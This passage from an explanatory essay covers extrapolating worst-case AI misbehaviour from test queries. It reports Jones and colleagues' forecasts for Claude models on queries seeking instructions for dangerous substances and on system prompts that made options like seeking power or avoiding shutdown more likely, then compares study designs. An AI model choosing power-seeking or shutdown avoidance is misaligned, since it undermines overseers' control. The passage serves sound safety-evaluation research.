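The paper prints the last step with the opposite sign for b. Jones and colleagues estimate a and b from the ten highest scores in the test set and extend the line to larger n. The result always converts back into a probability between 0 and 1, however far they extrapolate.

Under the formula, −log p for the worst query shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. The table shows an invented example with a factor of 0.75. Only the first two rows come from the test set.

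| Number of queries | −log p for the worst query | Probability that it produces the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.21 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 5.18 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 | 3.89 | 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.91 | 5.4% |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models, using requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance, and the researchers used between 100 and 1,000 of them to predict the worst among 10,000 to 90,000 others. Across all settings, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability, rising to 86% for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000.

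A factor of ten is a generous margin, but the average error across all settings was larger, at 1.7 orders of magnitude. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten were wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. In absolute terms the errors were small, because nearly all the probabilities were tiny. The method also did better than a simpler one that fits a normal distribution to all the scores and so depends mostly on ordinary queries. The simpler method underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the method based on the tail.

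Another experiment bears more directly on how behaviour varies with context. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts that gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different jobs and personalities, and asked it multiple-choice questions in which one option was harmful, such as seeking power or avoiding a shutdown. They predicted the highest probability of the harmful option under any system prompt in a larger set. The average error was 5 percentage points, or 14 points for questions where no system prompt in the test set had made the harmful option more likely than not.

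A law about a population of contexts can predict roughly how bad the worst of 90,000 system prompts will be, but not which prompt that will be or why. Predicting those would take a law that includes context as a variable. The rough estimate may be enough for a developer deciding whether to release a model, but a developer who wants to fix the model needs to know what causes the worst case.

Individual queries can all be fairly safe while the total risk is high. If every query has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure in 500,000 queries is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^500,000, or about 99%. Jones and colleagues found the same pattern with real probabilities, and their method can forecast both this total risk and the risk from the worst query.

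All these forecasts assume that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. Jones and colleagues say that they did not study other cases, and that attackers may adapt to the model while ordinary users find new uses for it. A small change in the mix of queries could make a forecast badly wrong. Suppose 1% of 100,000 future queries are of a kind missing from the test set, and each has a 10% chance of producing the unwanted behaviour. We should expect about 100 failures from these queries, which developers could not have predicted from the tail of the test scores. Developers can draw test queries from past use or a small trial release, which reduces the differences between testing and real use but does not account for changes over time. They can also keep updating the forecast as new queries arrive.

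### What each design supports

Rejecting a universal claim takes much less evidence than establishing one. If a supposed law clearly fails in a single context, and neither noise nor scoring explains the failure, the law doesn't hold everywhere. A law that holds in one context, or in five chosen for convenience, may still fail in others. The table shows the broadest claim that each kind of study can support about one version of a model.

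| Design | Broadest claim it supports |
|---|---|
| Many responses to one prompt | How the model responds to that prompt |
| Several wordings of one task | Whether the result survives those changes of wording |
| A few contexts that researchers selected | How behaviour differs among those contexts |
| A random sample from a defined population of contexts | The average in that population and how much its contexts vary |
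| Tests corrected with data from ordinary use | The average in that kind of use at that time |
| An extreme-value forecast | The likely worst case in a larger sample from the same population |
| A rule tested on kinds of context left out of the fitting | Behaviour in other contexts of those kinds, from their measured features |

When researchers test a rule on held-out contexts, it matters how they choose them. If they fit the rule to news articles, Reddit posts and essays and hold out a random tenth of the prompts, they test whether it works for more prompts of those three kinds. To test whether it works for a new kind, they have to leave out a whole kind, such as every essay, and predict it from the rest, as Smolin and Wilder did with whole subjects and framings. One successful prediction covers only one kind of context. A claim about new kinds in general needs many such tests, each leaving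 out a different kind, and their typical error shows how far to trust the rule in a context nobody has tried.
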